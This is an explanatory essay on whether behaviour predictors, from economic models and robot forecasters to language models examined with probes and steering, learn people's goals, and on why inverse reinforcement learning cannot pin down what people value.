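Mexico's PROGRESA program paid poor families to keep their children in school, and the government tested it in a randomized experiment. In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2002) used the experiment to check a model of how parents decide about schooling and having children. They estimated the model without data from after the program began, forecast the subsidy's effects, and compared the forecast with the experimental results. The later published version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, reports that the predicted effects were similar to the measured ones.

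None of the families in the estimation data had received the subsidy, so a model could not learn its effect by comparing families with and without it. It could instead learn from differences in children's wages. Suppose a family has an income of 1,000 pesos, its child could earn 300 by working, and the subsidy for attending school is 100. The family will have 1,100 pesos if the child attends and 1,300 if the child works. An unsubsidized family with an income of 1,100 and a child who could earn 200 faces the same choice. If parents care about money and schooling but not about where the money comes from, the second family's behavior predicts what the first will do.

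Todd and Wolpin's model is more elaborate than this example because it follows families' decisions over many years, but the example shows the role of goals more clearly. Once the two families are paired, the forecast is a pattern-based lookup in past records. Deciding which families to pair requires an assumption about what parents want. The pairing would be wrong if the program itself changed what parents wanted, for instance by persuading them that school matters more than they had thought.

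### Moving from one set of gambles to another

Two successful forecasts are too few to show how often economic models work in new settings. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) tested this more systematically with data from 44 groups of people in 14 earlier papers. Each person had stated the guaranteed amount of money they valued as much as a gamble with two possible prizes. The study compared two economic models, expected utility theory and prospect theory, with two general-purpose learning algorithms that had no theory of preference. One of the algorithms was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

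When trained and tested on the same group, the learning algorithms had slightly lower errors than the economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. Prospect theory's error was on average 6 percent higher than the forest's. The team then trained each method on one group, tested it on another, and divided its error by the smallest error any method achieved when fitted directly to the second group. At the 5th percentile, this ratio was 1.02 for both prospect theory and the forest. The forest often transferred well, but its failures were much worse than prospect theory's, with a ratio of 6.42 at the 95th percentile compared with 2.62.

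Andrews and colleagues explain the failures with an example. One group puts a value of \$3 on an even chance of \$10 or nothing. Another group puts a value of \$11 on a gamble that pays \$20 with a 10 percent chance and \$10 otherwise. Expected utility theory fitted to the first gamble predicts just under \$11 for the second. A decision tree trained only on the first gamble predicts \$3. The rule that people will pay 60 percent of the average payoff also fits the first gamble, but it predicts \$6.60 for the second. Both \$3 and \$6.60 are absurd, because the second gamble never pays less than \$10. A forecaster can rule them out just by assuming that people want more money.

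This advantage depends on the gambles differing between groups. Thirty of the groups came from a study that used nearly the same 27 gambles in 30 countries, and there the economic models and learning algorithms transferred about equally well. The countries differed in how people valued the gambles, and a good estimate of one country's preferences doesn't help predict choices in a country with different preferences. The forest did worst when its training gambles varied little. In three groups, every gamble had the same two prizes, and forests trained on those groups typically had about 5.5 times prospect theory's error, compared with 1.4 times for forests trained on the other groups.

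The economic models seem to have transferred better because of which patterns they extend to new gambles, not just because they were less flexible. Liang (2025) reports in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that prospect theory is quite flexible for gambles with two prizes. It scores 0.28 on a scale where 0 means that a theory can fit any pattern and 1 means that it fits random patterns no better than a crude baseline.

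Economic theories can also fail outside the usual experiments. Liang describes a study with Drew Fudenberg of how people play simple games. They started with a theory that each player makes the best reply to an opponent who moves at random. This theory predicted play in existing laboratory games very well. They then trained an algorithm to find games where the theory would fail, and had people play them. The theory predicted play in those games badly, although people's choices followed consistent patterns that another model could explain. The theory's good record had depended partly on which games researchers usually chose.

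Liang also cites a study by Michael Gechter and colleagues, in which economic models produced better recommendations than learning algorithms for cash-transfer programs in new places. She sees the two results as evidence that economic models capture something general, but thinks more studies are needed to show how widely this holds.

### A robot merging into traffic

A robot's forecast of what people will do can also change the situation, because the robot acts on it. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) simulated a robot car on a three-lane road with trucks blocking the center and right lanes ahead. A simulated human was driving another car up from behind. The robot did best if it merged into the left lane in front of that car, whose driver would slow down to make room.

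One version of the robot used a goal-based forecaster. It modeled the driver as wanting to make progress, keep to a lane, drive smoothly and avoid collisions, and used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much each goal mattered to the driver. Another version used a neural network that predicted the driver's movements directly. Both forecasters first learned from recordings of the driver alone on the road.

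The goal-based robot merged in front from the start. A driver who wants to avoid collisions will brake for a car that pulls in ahead, so the forecaster could predict this without having seen it. The robot with the network waited for the other car to pass. More recordings of the robot driving past at a steady speed didn't help, and neither did letting the robot collect its own data. The network predicted that nobody would make room, so the robot never pulled in and never collected an example of a driver making room. The network matched the goal-based forecaster only when it was also given examples of ideal merges, and it needed about ten times as much data.

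That tenfold saving comes from the best possible case for modeling goals, since the simulated driver had the kinds of wants and planning that the forecaster assumed. Swamy and colleagues then changed the driver in eight ways. Some versions had blind spots, some planned only one step ahead, and one was determined to stay in front of the robot. In most of these cases, the network caught up with the goal-based forecaster but didn't outperform it, even though the goal-based forecaster's assumptions were now wrong.

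However, the scores measured how well the robot drove, not how accurate its forecasts were. With the aggressive driver, the goal-based forecaster wrongly predicted that he would slow down a lot. The robot planned only a short time ahead, and over that time an accurate forecast would have made merging look like a mistake. The benefits of merging came later, so the wrong forecast led to better driving. In an earlier version of the task, the robot tried to get a driver ahead of it to move out of the way, and almost any forecast led to the right action.

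The goal-based forecaster also transferred better when the team trained it on the original driver and tested it on the altered ones. This too is only partly a sign of good forecasting, because several of the altered drivers were slower, which suited a robot that always expected people to let it in. Swamy and colleagues expect that networks will usually outperform goal-based forecasters if they get enough of the right data. They also caution that the goal-based forecaster depended on good early recordings. If those recordings had led it to ignore collisions, it could have got stuck behind the other car, as the network did.

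### Editing beliefs and desires

If a forecaster has separate variables for what a person believes and wants, researchers can change one and see whether the forecast changes as it should. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built a network for this and tested it on simulated pedestrians. The pedestrians walked among 24 places of six kinds, such as places to eat, study or exercise. Each pedestrian had fixed preferences and might wrongly believe that a few places were closed.

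The network used a pedestrian's earlier trips to estimate those preferences and beliefs, then combined the estimates with the current path to predict where the pedestrian was going. This design is called a bottleneck because earlier trips can affect the forecast only through the estimates. The simulator supplied the true preferences and beliefs for training, which no dataset of real people could provide.

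Editing desires had a large effect. With half of the path visible, the researchers replaced a pedestrian's estimated preferences with a wish for one kind of place. The predicted probability that the pedestrian was going to that kind of place rose by an average of 34 percentage points, and by 33 for pedestrians who weren't in the training data.

Editing beliefs had a much smaller effect. In the simulator, nobody sets off for a place they believe is closed, so marking a pedestrian's destination as closed should have reduced its probability to zero, but it fell by only 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. False beliefs were rare in the training data, and the network was poor at detecting them. Ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because a version with no belief variable predicted destinations about as well. A forecaster can therefore do well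 on normal days without a working belief variable, even though beliefs will matter when a place closes.

In a harder test, the researchers made the same edit to the simulated pedestrian, who then chose a new destination. The edited network's top prediction matched that destination in only 6 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the conditions. The destination was among its top five predictions in 33 to 47 percent of cases, well above chance.

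Doering and colleagues trained a second network with the same information about preferences and beliefs but no bottleneck, so its forecasts could use everything it had extracted from earlier trips. The table shows how often each network correctly predicted the destinations of pedestrians with combinations of false beliefs that were absent from training.

| Pedestrians and visible path | Bottleneck | No bottleneck |
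|---|---|---|
| Familiar, half the path | 34.4% | 28.5% |
| Familiar, whole path | 51.9% | 43.6% |
| New, half the path | 38.0% | 28.8% |
| New, whole path | 55.9% | 44.9% |

These results favor the bottleneck, but the advantage is not consistent. In another set of training runs, scored on pedestrians with familiar combinations of beliefs, the network without a bottleneck was right 25.3 percent of the time, compared with 19.6 percent for the network with one. When false beliefs were much more common, the two were about equal. Doering and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck isn't reliably more accurate, and that its real advantage is that people can edit it.

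Neither network is a strong forecaster. Both were wrong about half the time even after seeing the whole path, which ends at the destination. An inverse planner given the simulator's preference for short routes was right 94 percent of the time. With only half the path visible, the planner did about as well as the bottleneck network.

### Training on more kinds of situation

A forecaster may not need a designed goal variable if its training data include enough relevant changes. ToMnet learned to predict agents on new maps by training on many maps, and Centaur remained accurate when a familiar task had a new cover story. When Andrews and colleagues trained on three groups of people instead of one, the gap between the learning algorithms and the economic models shrank. The network in the merging task had never seen a driver make room, and adding suitable examples solved the problem.

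The same reply applies to BART. A network trained on commuters in dozens of cities, some of which had opened railways, could have learned how people respond to a fast new train, so BART would not have been a new kind of situation for that network.

Such a network needs varied data, and more of the same data is no substitute. A million recordings of a street without roadwork don't show how people get around a barrier. Even varied records can lack the information a forecast needs. Suppose the records show that the woman goes to the café on the same days as her friend. She might go because her friend does, or the reverse. Both explanations fit the records equally well, but they lead to different forecasts for a day when the friend is ill. To learn which is right, a forecaster needs data from a day when something kept one of them at home, or some assumption about why people go to cafés.

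Goals are one source of such assumptions, so they are most useful when a change is unlike anything in the data but people still want the same things. Larger and more varied training data leaves fewer changes of this kind, though a new tax or a new disease can still be one.

### What a robust predictor must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if varied data made a network robust to every change, the network would have learned a causal model, a description of what influences what and how strongly. The result holds for any training method or network design.

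Their theorem is about a system that makes a decision and gets a score, and a forecaster whose score depends on its accuracy is a special case. The changes are *interventions*, which alter one part of the environment directly, such as closing the café or keeping the friend at home. The system learns which intervention $\sigma$ has occurred but can't retrain. It counts as robust if its expected score is always within $\delta$ of the best possible:

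$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta \quad \text{for every } \sigma$$

Here $U$ is the score, $\pi_\sigma$ is the system's policy after the intervention and $\pi^*_\sigma$ is the best policy. If $\delta$ is zero, the causal model of everything that affects the score can be reconstructed from the system's decisions, except in some finely balanced cases. If $\delta$ is small, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to $\delta$. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions after any of these interventions.

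The proof infers a forecaster's probabilities from the points at which its yes-or-no answers change. Suppose a forecaster answers only yes or no to whether the woman will enter the café, and we want to know the probability it assigns to her entering when there is roadwork. We tell it that someone will lead her inside with probability $q$, and that otherwise she will face the roadwork and decide for herself. If $p$ is the chance that she goes in despite the roadwork, her total chance of going in is $q + (1-q)p$. As we raise $q$, an ideal forecaster switches from no to yes when this total passes one half. If it switches at $q = 0.375$, then $p$ must be 0.2. Richens and Everitt use many such switching points to recover the whole causal model.

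The theorem applies to predictors of people as long as their forecasts don't influence what people do. That condition excludes the merging robot, whose forecasts affected how it drove and therefore how the other driver responded. Richens and Everitt expect they could extend the result to such cases. If a woman's goal is one of the causes of her actions, a fully robust predictor must have learned how that goal influences what she does.

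But full robustness is an extreme requirement, because it covers interventions on every relevant part of the environment, including parts the predictor can't observe. A predictor of the woman's walk would have to stay accurate after someone changed what she wanted, what she believed or how tired she was. Nobody has shown this for any predictor of people, and Doering's network responded only weakly to edited beliefs, which suggests how hard it would be. Richens and Everitt expect a predictor robust to fewer changes to have learned only some causal relationships.

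The theorem applies to whichever variables the interventions change, so the causal model doesn't have to describe people in terms of goals. Dennett's Martians, who predict human behavior from physics alone, would satisfy the theorem with a causal model of particles. A predictor must have learned about goals only if goals are variables that someone can change and that affect the forecast.

Here, "learned" means only that someone could reconstruct the causal model from the predictor's answers to enough questions. The theorem doesn't show that any part of the network represents the woman's goal, or that a probe could find it.

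## Whether predictors come to represent goals internally

Richens and Everitt's theorem is about what someone could reconstruct from a predictor's answers, while an older argument from the mathematics of optimal prediction is about what the predictor's internal state has to contain. Suppose two women are walking east at the same pace, and one of them has just waved at someone in the café window. Both will almost certainly take another step east, so a forecaster could treat them alike for now. But at the café door, the one who waved is much more likely to go in, and a forecaster that had discarded the wave would predict less accurately than it could have.

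An optimal forecaster can therefore give two histories $h$ and $h'$ the same internal state only if they imply the same probabilities for everything that follows:

$$P(\text{future} \mid h) = P(\text{future} \mid h')$$

If people with different goals go on to behave differently, and their past contains clues to their goals, the forecaster's state must carry the information in those clues. It doesn't have to carry it in a separate or readable form, or as anything we would call a goal. The tally of steps on the open street is an example. When $\beta$ is 1 and the woman has taken $k$ more steps east than west,

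$$\log \frac{P(\text{café})}{P(\text{bookshop})} = 2k$$

A simple probe could therefore read the exact probability of each destination from a network that only kept the tally.

The argument applies most directly to a recurrent network, whose only record of the past is a summary passed from each step to the next. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can access the whole earlier sequence at every step, so it could make no use of the wave until the woman reached the door, then retrieve it.

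### Belief states inside a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers keep such distinctions anyway. They generated sequences of symbols from hidden Markov models, which move at random among a few hidden states and emit a symbol with each move. An observer who sees only the symbols can do no better than keep a probability for each hidden state. This list of probabilities is a *belief state*, $\eta$, and each new symbol $x$ updates it:

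$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The table $T^{(x)}$ gives the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. Inverse planning uses the same Bayesian calculation, with goals in place of hidden states.

One of the processes has three hidden states, so every belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol, then used linear regression to look for the belief states in its activity. They found the fractal on a plane within the 64-dimensional space of that activity. It emerged gradually during training and also appeared for sequences left out of the regression. It disappeared when they shuffled which belief state went with which sequence.

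Their second process matches the case of the two women more closely. It emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two match. Many of its 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next symbol and differ only in those they give for later symbols. The network mostly kept these states apart, although training on the next symbol might have led it to merge them. The distances between belief states in the network's activity closely followed the true distances ($R^2$ of 0.95) and followed differences in the next-symbol forecast much less well (0.31). The researchers found this arrangement only when they combined the activity of all the layers.

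Training produced the linear representation of belief states, but prediction doesn't require it. Shai and colleagues point to a hand-built transformer that solves the second task perfectly without one. They didn't test whether their own networks used the belief states. Their processes had three to five hidden states and at most three symbols. For natural language, the possible belief states would need far more dimensions than a network has, so the network would have to compress them, and nobody knows whether the compressed version would still represent people's goals.

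### Inferring the writer

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that language models sometimes form partial representations of writers' beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then shape the text the models produce. What a writer believes and wants affects what they write next, so a model that predicts the next word well should infer something about the writer, even though its training text doesn't label anyone's state of mind.

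Andreas illustrates the argument with a toy encyclopedia written by three types of author. The first type believes one set of statements, the second believes another, and the third believes both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles without author labels. Partway through an article, a linear probe could identify the author's type with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, 89 percent of its output fit that type.

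These authors differ in their beliefs rather than their goals. As evidence about intentions, Andreas cites an experiment by Alec Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. The activity of a single neuron predicted with 92 percent accuracy whether a movie review was positive, and fixing its value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote. Andreas takes the neuron to represent the writer's intention to express an attitude, but it could just as well represent the tone of the text.

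The evidence about desires is weaker still, because it comes only from outputs. On questions that people often answer wrongly online, a prompt attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38 to 58 percent. Describing a goal evidently affects the output, but that experiment didn't test whether the model represents the goal internally. Andreas presents all these findings as "narrow slices useful for specific tasks."

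### Skill, status and belief

To look inside larger models, researchers usually combine reading with altering. A network's activity at one point is a long list of numbers, $x$. A linear probe learns weights $w$ and computes

$$P(\text{yes}) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity. The researchers then push the activity along a direction $v$, often the probe's own, and see whether the output changes as expected:

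$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, looked for a representation of player skill in a language model trained on the text of 16 million Lichess games. A probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 69.3 percent on a network with random weights, which means that much of the accuracy didn't depend on anything the model had learned.

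Shifting the activity toward high skill raised the model's win rate against a weak setting of Stockfish from 16.7 to 43.2 percent in games that began with 20 random moves, but only from 69.6 to 72.3 percent in ordinary games. Shifting it toward low skill lowered the win rate in ordinary games to 11.9 percent. Karvonen suggests that the random openings led the model to estimate low skill and so predict weak moves. The model therefore seems to use an estimate of a player's skill in forecasting, but this is not an estimate of a goal, since strong and weak players are both trying to win.

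Chatbots also form estimates of the people they talk to. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on a version of Meta's Llama 2, using conversations in which language models played the users. The probes identified the user's age, gender, education and economic status with 94 to 98 percent accuracy. The team then altered the chatbot's estimate of each attribute while it answered 30 questions whose answers might depend on that attribute. With the most effective directions, a judge model matched the answers to the altered estimate in 93 to 100 percent of cases. When the team set the estimate of economic status to low, the chatbot answered that there were no direct flights to Hawaii.

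Income helps predict what someone will ask for, but it isn't a goal. Beliefs are closer to goals, because a planner needs both. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories such as one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. In the language model Mistral-7B, many *attention heads*, the components that move information between words, carried information about what was really in the pitcher. Noor's belief could be decoded with over 80 percent accuracy, but only from a small group of heads.

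The unaltered model answered only 33 percent of questions about false beliefs correctly, where guessing would get 50. Pushing those heads toward "Noor believes this, and it is false" raised the figure to 66 percent but lowered accuracy on true beliefs from 95 to 85. Pushing only toward "Noor believes this" had almost no effect. In the test most relevant to forecasting, the model had to predict what the character would do next. A similar push raised its accuracy on false-belief stories from 30 to 41 percent, still worse than guessing. The belief representation clearly influenced the model's answers, but the model used it poorly.

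### What a sender wants

Some 2026 work looks for internal representations of goals themselves. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) studied what people want when they share something they have made. The sender of each message first either expressed pride or asked for blunt criticism, then ended with the same words in both cases, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Because the endings were identical, a probe reading the model's activity at the end had to rely on something the model had carried over from earlier in the message.

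The probe identified the sender's wish almost perfectly in six models, even with phrasings it had not been trained on. A classifier that used only the words did no better than guessing on those phrasings. In a harder version, senders never stated what they wanted, and the model had to infer it from details such as whether the birdhouse was a birthday present or part of a portfolio. The probe was still right 87 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the word-only classifier.

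Kwon also probed earlier versions of two of the models, which had been trained only to predict text and not yet to act as assistants. The probes identified the stated wishes with 99 percent accuracy. This is good evidence for Andreas's first claim, at least for simple wishes that the text makes fairly clear.

The evidence for his second claim, that models act on what they represent, was weaker. Three of the six models gave feedback to 35 to 43 percent of the senders who only wanted recognition. In the smallest of the three, the probe was perfectly accurate at layer 24, but pushing the activity there didn't change the replies. Pushing it at layer 30 raised the share of replies that respected the sender's wish from 65 to 98 percent. In two of the models, the push also made feedback rare for senders who had asked for it. For another pair of wishes, to be heard or to be helped, the probe worked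 moderately well, but pushing along its direction had no more effect than pushing in random directions.

However, Kwon's tests measured only chatbots' replies, not their forecasts. A chatbot could use information about what someone wants to predict their next message, even if it doesn't use that information when it answers them.

### Goals that a model re-reads

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for a model's own goals while it wrote programs with several steps. They copied the output of 122 attention heads into a separate run of the same model and prompted that run to describe the operation under way. Three tokens before the original model started a step, the description was right at least 90 percent of the time. *CoSToM* (2026) uses a similar technique to look for the beliefs, desires and intentions of people in a dialogue.

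The team then moved the heads' output from a Python program into a C++ program. Up to 96 percent of the time, the model carried out the same step in C++, using different code. This is a much better sign of a goal than an accurate probe, because the internal state determined the result while the code varied with the language, just as a person walking to a destination takes another route when the sidewalk closes.

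But the prompt had listed these steps, so the model did not have to infer a goal from someone's behavior. The same technique did much worse when the model had to infer what was wanted. In 39 tasks, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as pairs of opposites, without stating it, and the description named the rule 36 percent of the time on average.

The model also didn't seem to keep a representation of each goal throughout its work. When Sen Sharma and colleagues changed which task description a set of 250 attention heads could read, the model switched to a step from the other description about 94 percent of the time. They conclude that it repeatedly re-reads the task, compares it with the code so far and works out what remains. A forecaster of people that worked this way might represent a goal only when it mattered, so a probe applied at another time would miss it.

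### Readable, unused or mistaken

A probe can work even if the model never uses the information the probe reads, but failing to change the output by steering along the probe's direction doesn't prove that the information is unused. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the best direction for detecting a concept differed from the best one for changing the output in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Chen and colleagues had similarly found that the probes that read users' attributes most accurately in their chatbot were less effective at controlling its answers than probes trained on a different part of the conversation.

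A probe can also detect something that is only correlated with its target. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that probes trained to detect true statements failed on simple negations. They may have learned features that were correlated with truth in the training examples. Similarly, a probe for "going to the café" could learn "heading east" and still score very well if the café is to the east and no obstacles force a detour.

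Altering the activity wouldn't necessarily expose the mistake, because a network that only tallied steps would pass that test, as the constant-velocity model does. The detour around the roadwork would. Once the woman is back at the crossing, the tally is zero, which implies that the two shops are equally likely, while an inverse planner still gives the café a much higher probability.

### Good orbits without gravity

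A model can also forecast nearly perfectly without having learned the law behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated planetary orbits from 10 million solar systems. Its forecasts of planets' positions in new systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

In the simulation, the planets moved according to Newton's law, by which the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the distance $r$ between them:

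$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The team trained the network further to output this force, giving it the true value at 1 percent of the points on the orbits of our solar system. It predicted the force poorly at the other points. They then trained it on forces from thousands of other systems and had a program search for the formula that best matched its predictions. The program found a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a simple model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

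This test may seem unfair, since a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit and a model can predict the orbit without tracking it. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by supplying two true forces from each test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and got similar results. But the objection matters for forecasts of people, because a model can likewise predict someone's path without distinguishing whether they are keeping a promise or like cheap coffee.

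In a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*, the researchers train a network further on many small, invented datasets in which the right answer depends only on the system's true state. A network that has organized its knowledge around that state should give the same answer to any two sequences that lead to the same state. The orbit network often gave different answers when the states were similar, and it also often gave similar answers when the states differed.

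Networks trained on Othello also did poorly. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong in a way that left the legal moves unchanged. They conclude that it had recovered "enough of" the board to predict legal moves. This is compatible with the earlier finding that probes can read the squares from Othello-GPT's activity, because the board could be present there without the network readily using it to learn something new. The inductive bias probe measures that use, while an ordinary probe measures only whether the information is present.

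### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that part of the trouble was how the orbit network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn which symbols stood for nearby positions. It learned this only roughly, and so could hardly have learned a law that depends on accurate distances.

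Liu and colleagues trained new networks on simpler orbits, using ordinary coordinates with random noise added. They varied how many past positions each network received, then probed for quantities describing the force on the planet, as in Newton's theory, and the shape of its elliptical orbit, as in Johannes Kepler's earlier theory. The table shows how well the probes worked, where 1 is perfect.

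| Past positions the network could see | Force | Shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with a long memory seems to have fitted an ellipse and continued along it. It also made the better forecasts, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So training for accuracy favored a summary of the path over the force that caused it. If nobody had probed for ellipses, a probe score of 0.9 for the force might have been mistaken for evidence that this network had learned Newton's law.

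### Whether the same could hold for people

A network trained on long records of each walker's movements might learn the shape of their usual routes, as the orbit network learned ellipses, and forecast well without representing where they want to go. Shortening its memory probably wouldn't lead it to represent goals. A planet's last two positions determine the rest of its orbit, but a walker's last two steps show only speed and direction, so a network limited to those would probably learn something like the constant-velocity model.

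Language models have an advantage over the orbit network because people constantly write about what they want and why they did things, whereas that network's data did not include forces. This may be why Kwon could read senders' wishes so easily, even from models trained only to predict text. It is also a reason not to expect the same result from models trained on movement or purchase data, which records actions without explanations.

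Model size alone seems to matter less than one might expect, though none of these studies varied it mainly to learn about people's goals. Doubling the layers in Karvonen's chess model raised the accuracy of the skill probe only from 88.6 to 90.5 percent. Kwon's probe was already perfect on a model with 3 billion parameters. The larger models were more likely to respect the sender's wish, but so were two of the smaller ones. In a simplified version of the orbit task, Liu and colleagues found that more data gave the network a better map of space, while enlarging its representation of each position soon stopped helping. With 7,000 bins, even the gains from more data eventually slowed, and using fewer bins helped far more.

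The variety of the data probably matters more, as it does for forecasts of new situations. If the data include closed sidewalks and relocated shops, a network can predict better by representing destinations and not just usual routes, though it could still learn a separate rule for each kind of change.

An inductive bias probe could help tell these possibilities apart. Researchers could take a network trained to forecast walkers and train it further on a few examples of a new task, such as predicting which walkers would turn back if they heard the café had closed. If the network had organized what it learned around destinations, it should make the same prediction for two women walking to the café from opposite ends of the street. A network that had learned only routes would need training examples from both directions.

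## Why accurate prediction does not settle what people value

A network that represents the woman's destination might still not represent why she is going there. Inverse reinforcement learning can recover her reasons only if different reasons would produce different behavior. This is a question of *identifiability*, which is whether an unlimited amount of the available kind of data could single out one value of an unknown quantity.

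### Different rewards, same behavior

Suppose the café is worth 2 units more to the woman than the bookshop, and $\beta$, which sets how reliably she picks the better option, is 1. Boltzmann rationality then gives the café a probability of 0.88. The probability is the same if the café is worth only 1 unit more and $\beta$ is 2:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1\times 2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\times 1}} \approx 0.88$$

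If a model predicts a person's choices from the product of how much she cares and how carefully she chooses, her choices can't show whether she cares a lot and chooses carelessly or cares less and chooses carefully. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat differences of scale as superficial, because doubling every reward leaves a person's ranking of the options unchanged. That is reasonable for a robot that serves one person, but a robot that divides its time between two people has to account for which of them would be more disappointed, and they could behave identically even if one cares more.

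Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a less obvious ambiguity in 1999, called *potential shaping*. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$, $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count, and $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1, the woman loses 1 point for every pace she walks, and $\Phi$ is minus twice her distance from the café in paces. Under the new reward function, she gains 1 point for a pace toward the café and loses 3 for a pace away. The old function describes someone who dislikes walking, while the new one describes someone who enjoys getting closer to the café.

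Both reward functions lead to the same behavior because the added terms cancel along the way, leaving only the difference between the potential at the end and at the start. If she starts three paces away, every route to the café gains 6 points, so the best route stays the best by the same margin. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result that behavior alone can identify a reward function only up to a potential of this kind.

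Shaping is often harmless. If a person is Boltzmann-rational, and the observer knows the environment and $\gamma$, then every reward function that fits her behavior ranks all policies in that environment the same way, so an assistant could safely act on any of them. Her mistakes help, because how often she picks a worse option indicates how much worse she finds it. If she always went straight to the café, the observer couldn't tell whether her second choice was the bookshop or the bus stop.

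### Separating wants from planning

That result depends on knowing how the person chooses. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who lacks this knowledge. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all of the person's biases. The observer already knows the person's whole policy $\pi$, so there is nothing left to predict. The observer's task is to find the pair $(p, R)$ for which $p(R) = \pi$.

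They prove that every reward function can fit the observed behavior when paired with some planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. The table shows three planner-reward pairs that fit the woman's behavior.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| To be in the café | Does what best serves her wants | Goes to the café |
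| To stay out of the café | Does what worst serves her wants | Goes to the café |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine | Goes to the café |

These pairs also give the same predictions for situations that haven't come up yet. If the café moves across the road, a woman who wants to avoid it but always does the worst thing for her goal will cross the road to reach it, just like a woman who wants to go there and chooses well. Watching what she does in new surroundings therefore can't show whether she wants to reach the café or avoid it.

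Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair of wants and way of planning. Suppose a program contains the woman's real wants and her real way of planning. A few more lines can run that program, treat its output as a fixed routine and set her wants to zero. A few characters can reverse the signs of both her wants and her planning. Another short addition can give her 1 point for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the most points available now. The right pair can therefore never be much simpler than these wrong ones.

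A sensible account of a person's wants and biases may well be much more complex than some others that predict the same behavior, because it has to include details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this only as a conjecture, supported by the long history of failed attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality. The argument about reversed signs is stronger, since it requires only a programming language in which reversing a sign is easy.

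### Assumptions, more data and testimony

Nobody thinks the woman is trying to avoid the café. To rule that out, it is enough to assume that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" and argue that people must share many of them, because people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. The theorem shows that an observer needs assumptions that don't come from the data, but it doesn't show that they are hard to find.

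It is harder to infer what people value when sensible assumptions conflict. If someone turns down a good but risky bet, one observer may conclude that they prefer safety, and another that they misjudged the odds. Jarrett and colleagues make this dependence on assumptions explicit in their framework for modeling decisions. Researchers choose the form of the planner, then use the data to estimate how optimistic or flexible the person appears relative to it. The same behavior could be described differently if they chose another planner.

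Observing people in more environments removes some of the ambiguity. Suppose the woman's points depend only on where she is and which way she steps. If roadwork blocks the sidewalk, a woman who earns a point for stepping toward the café, as in the shaped version, would keep stepping into the barrier to collect points, while one who dislikes walking would not. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that two suitably different environments, or two different discount rates, are typically enough to identify this kind of reward function. Amin and Singh let the observer choose the environments and find that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

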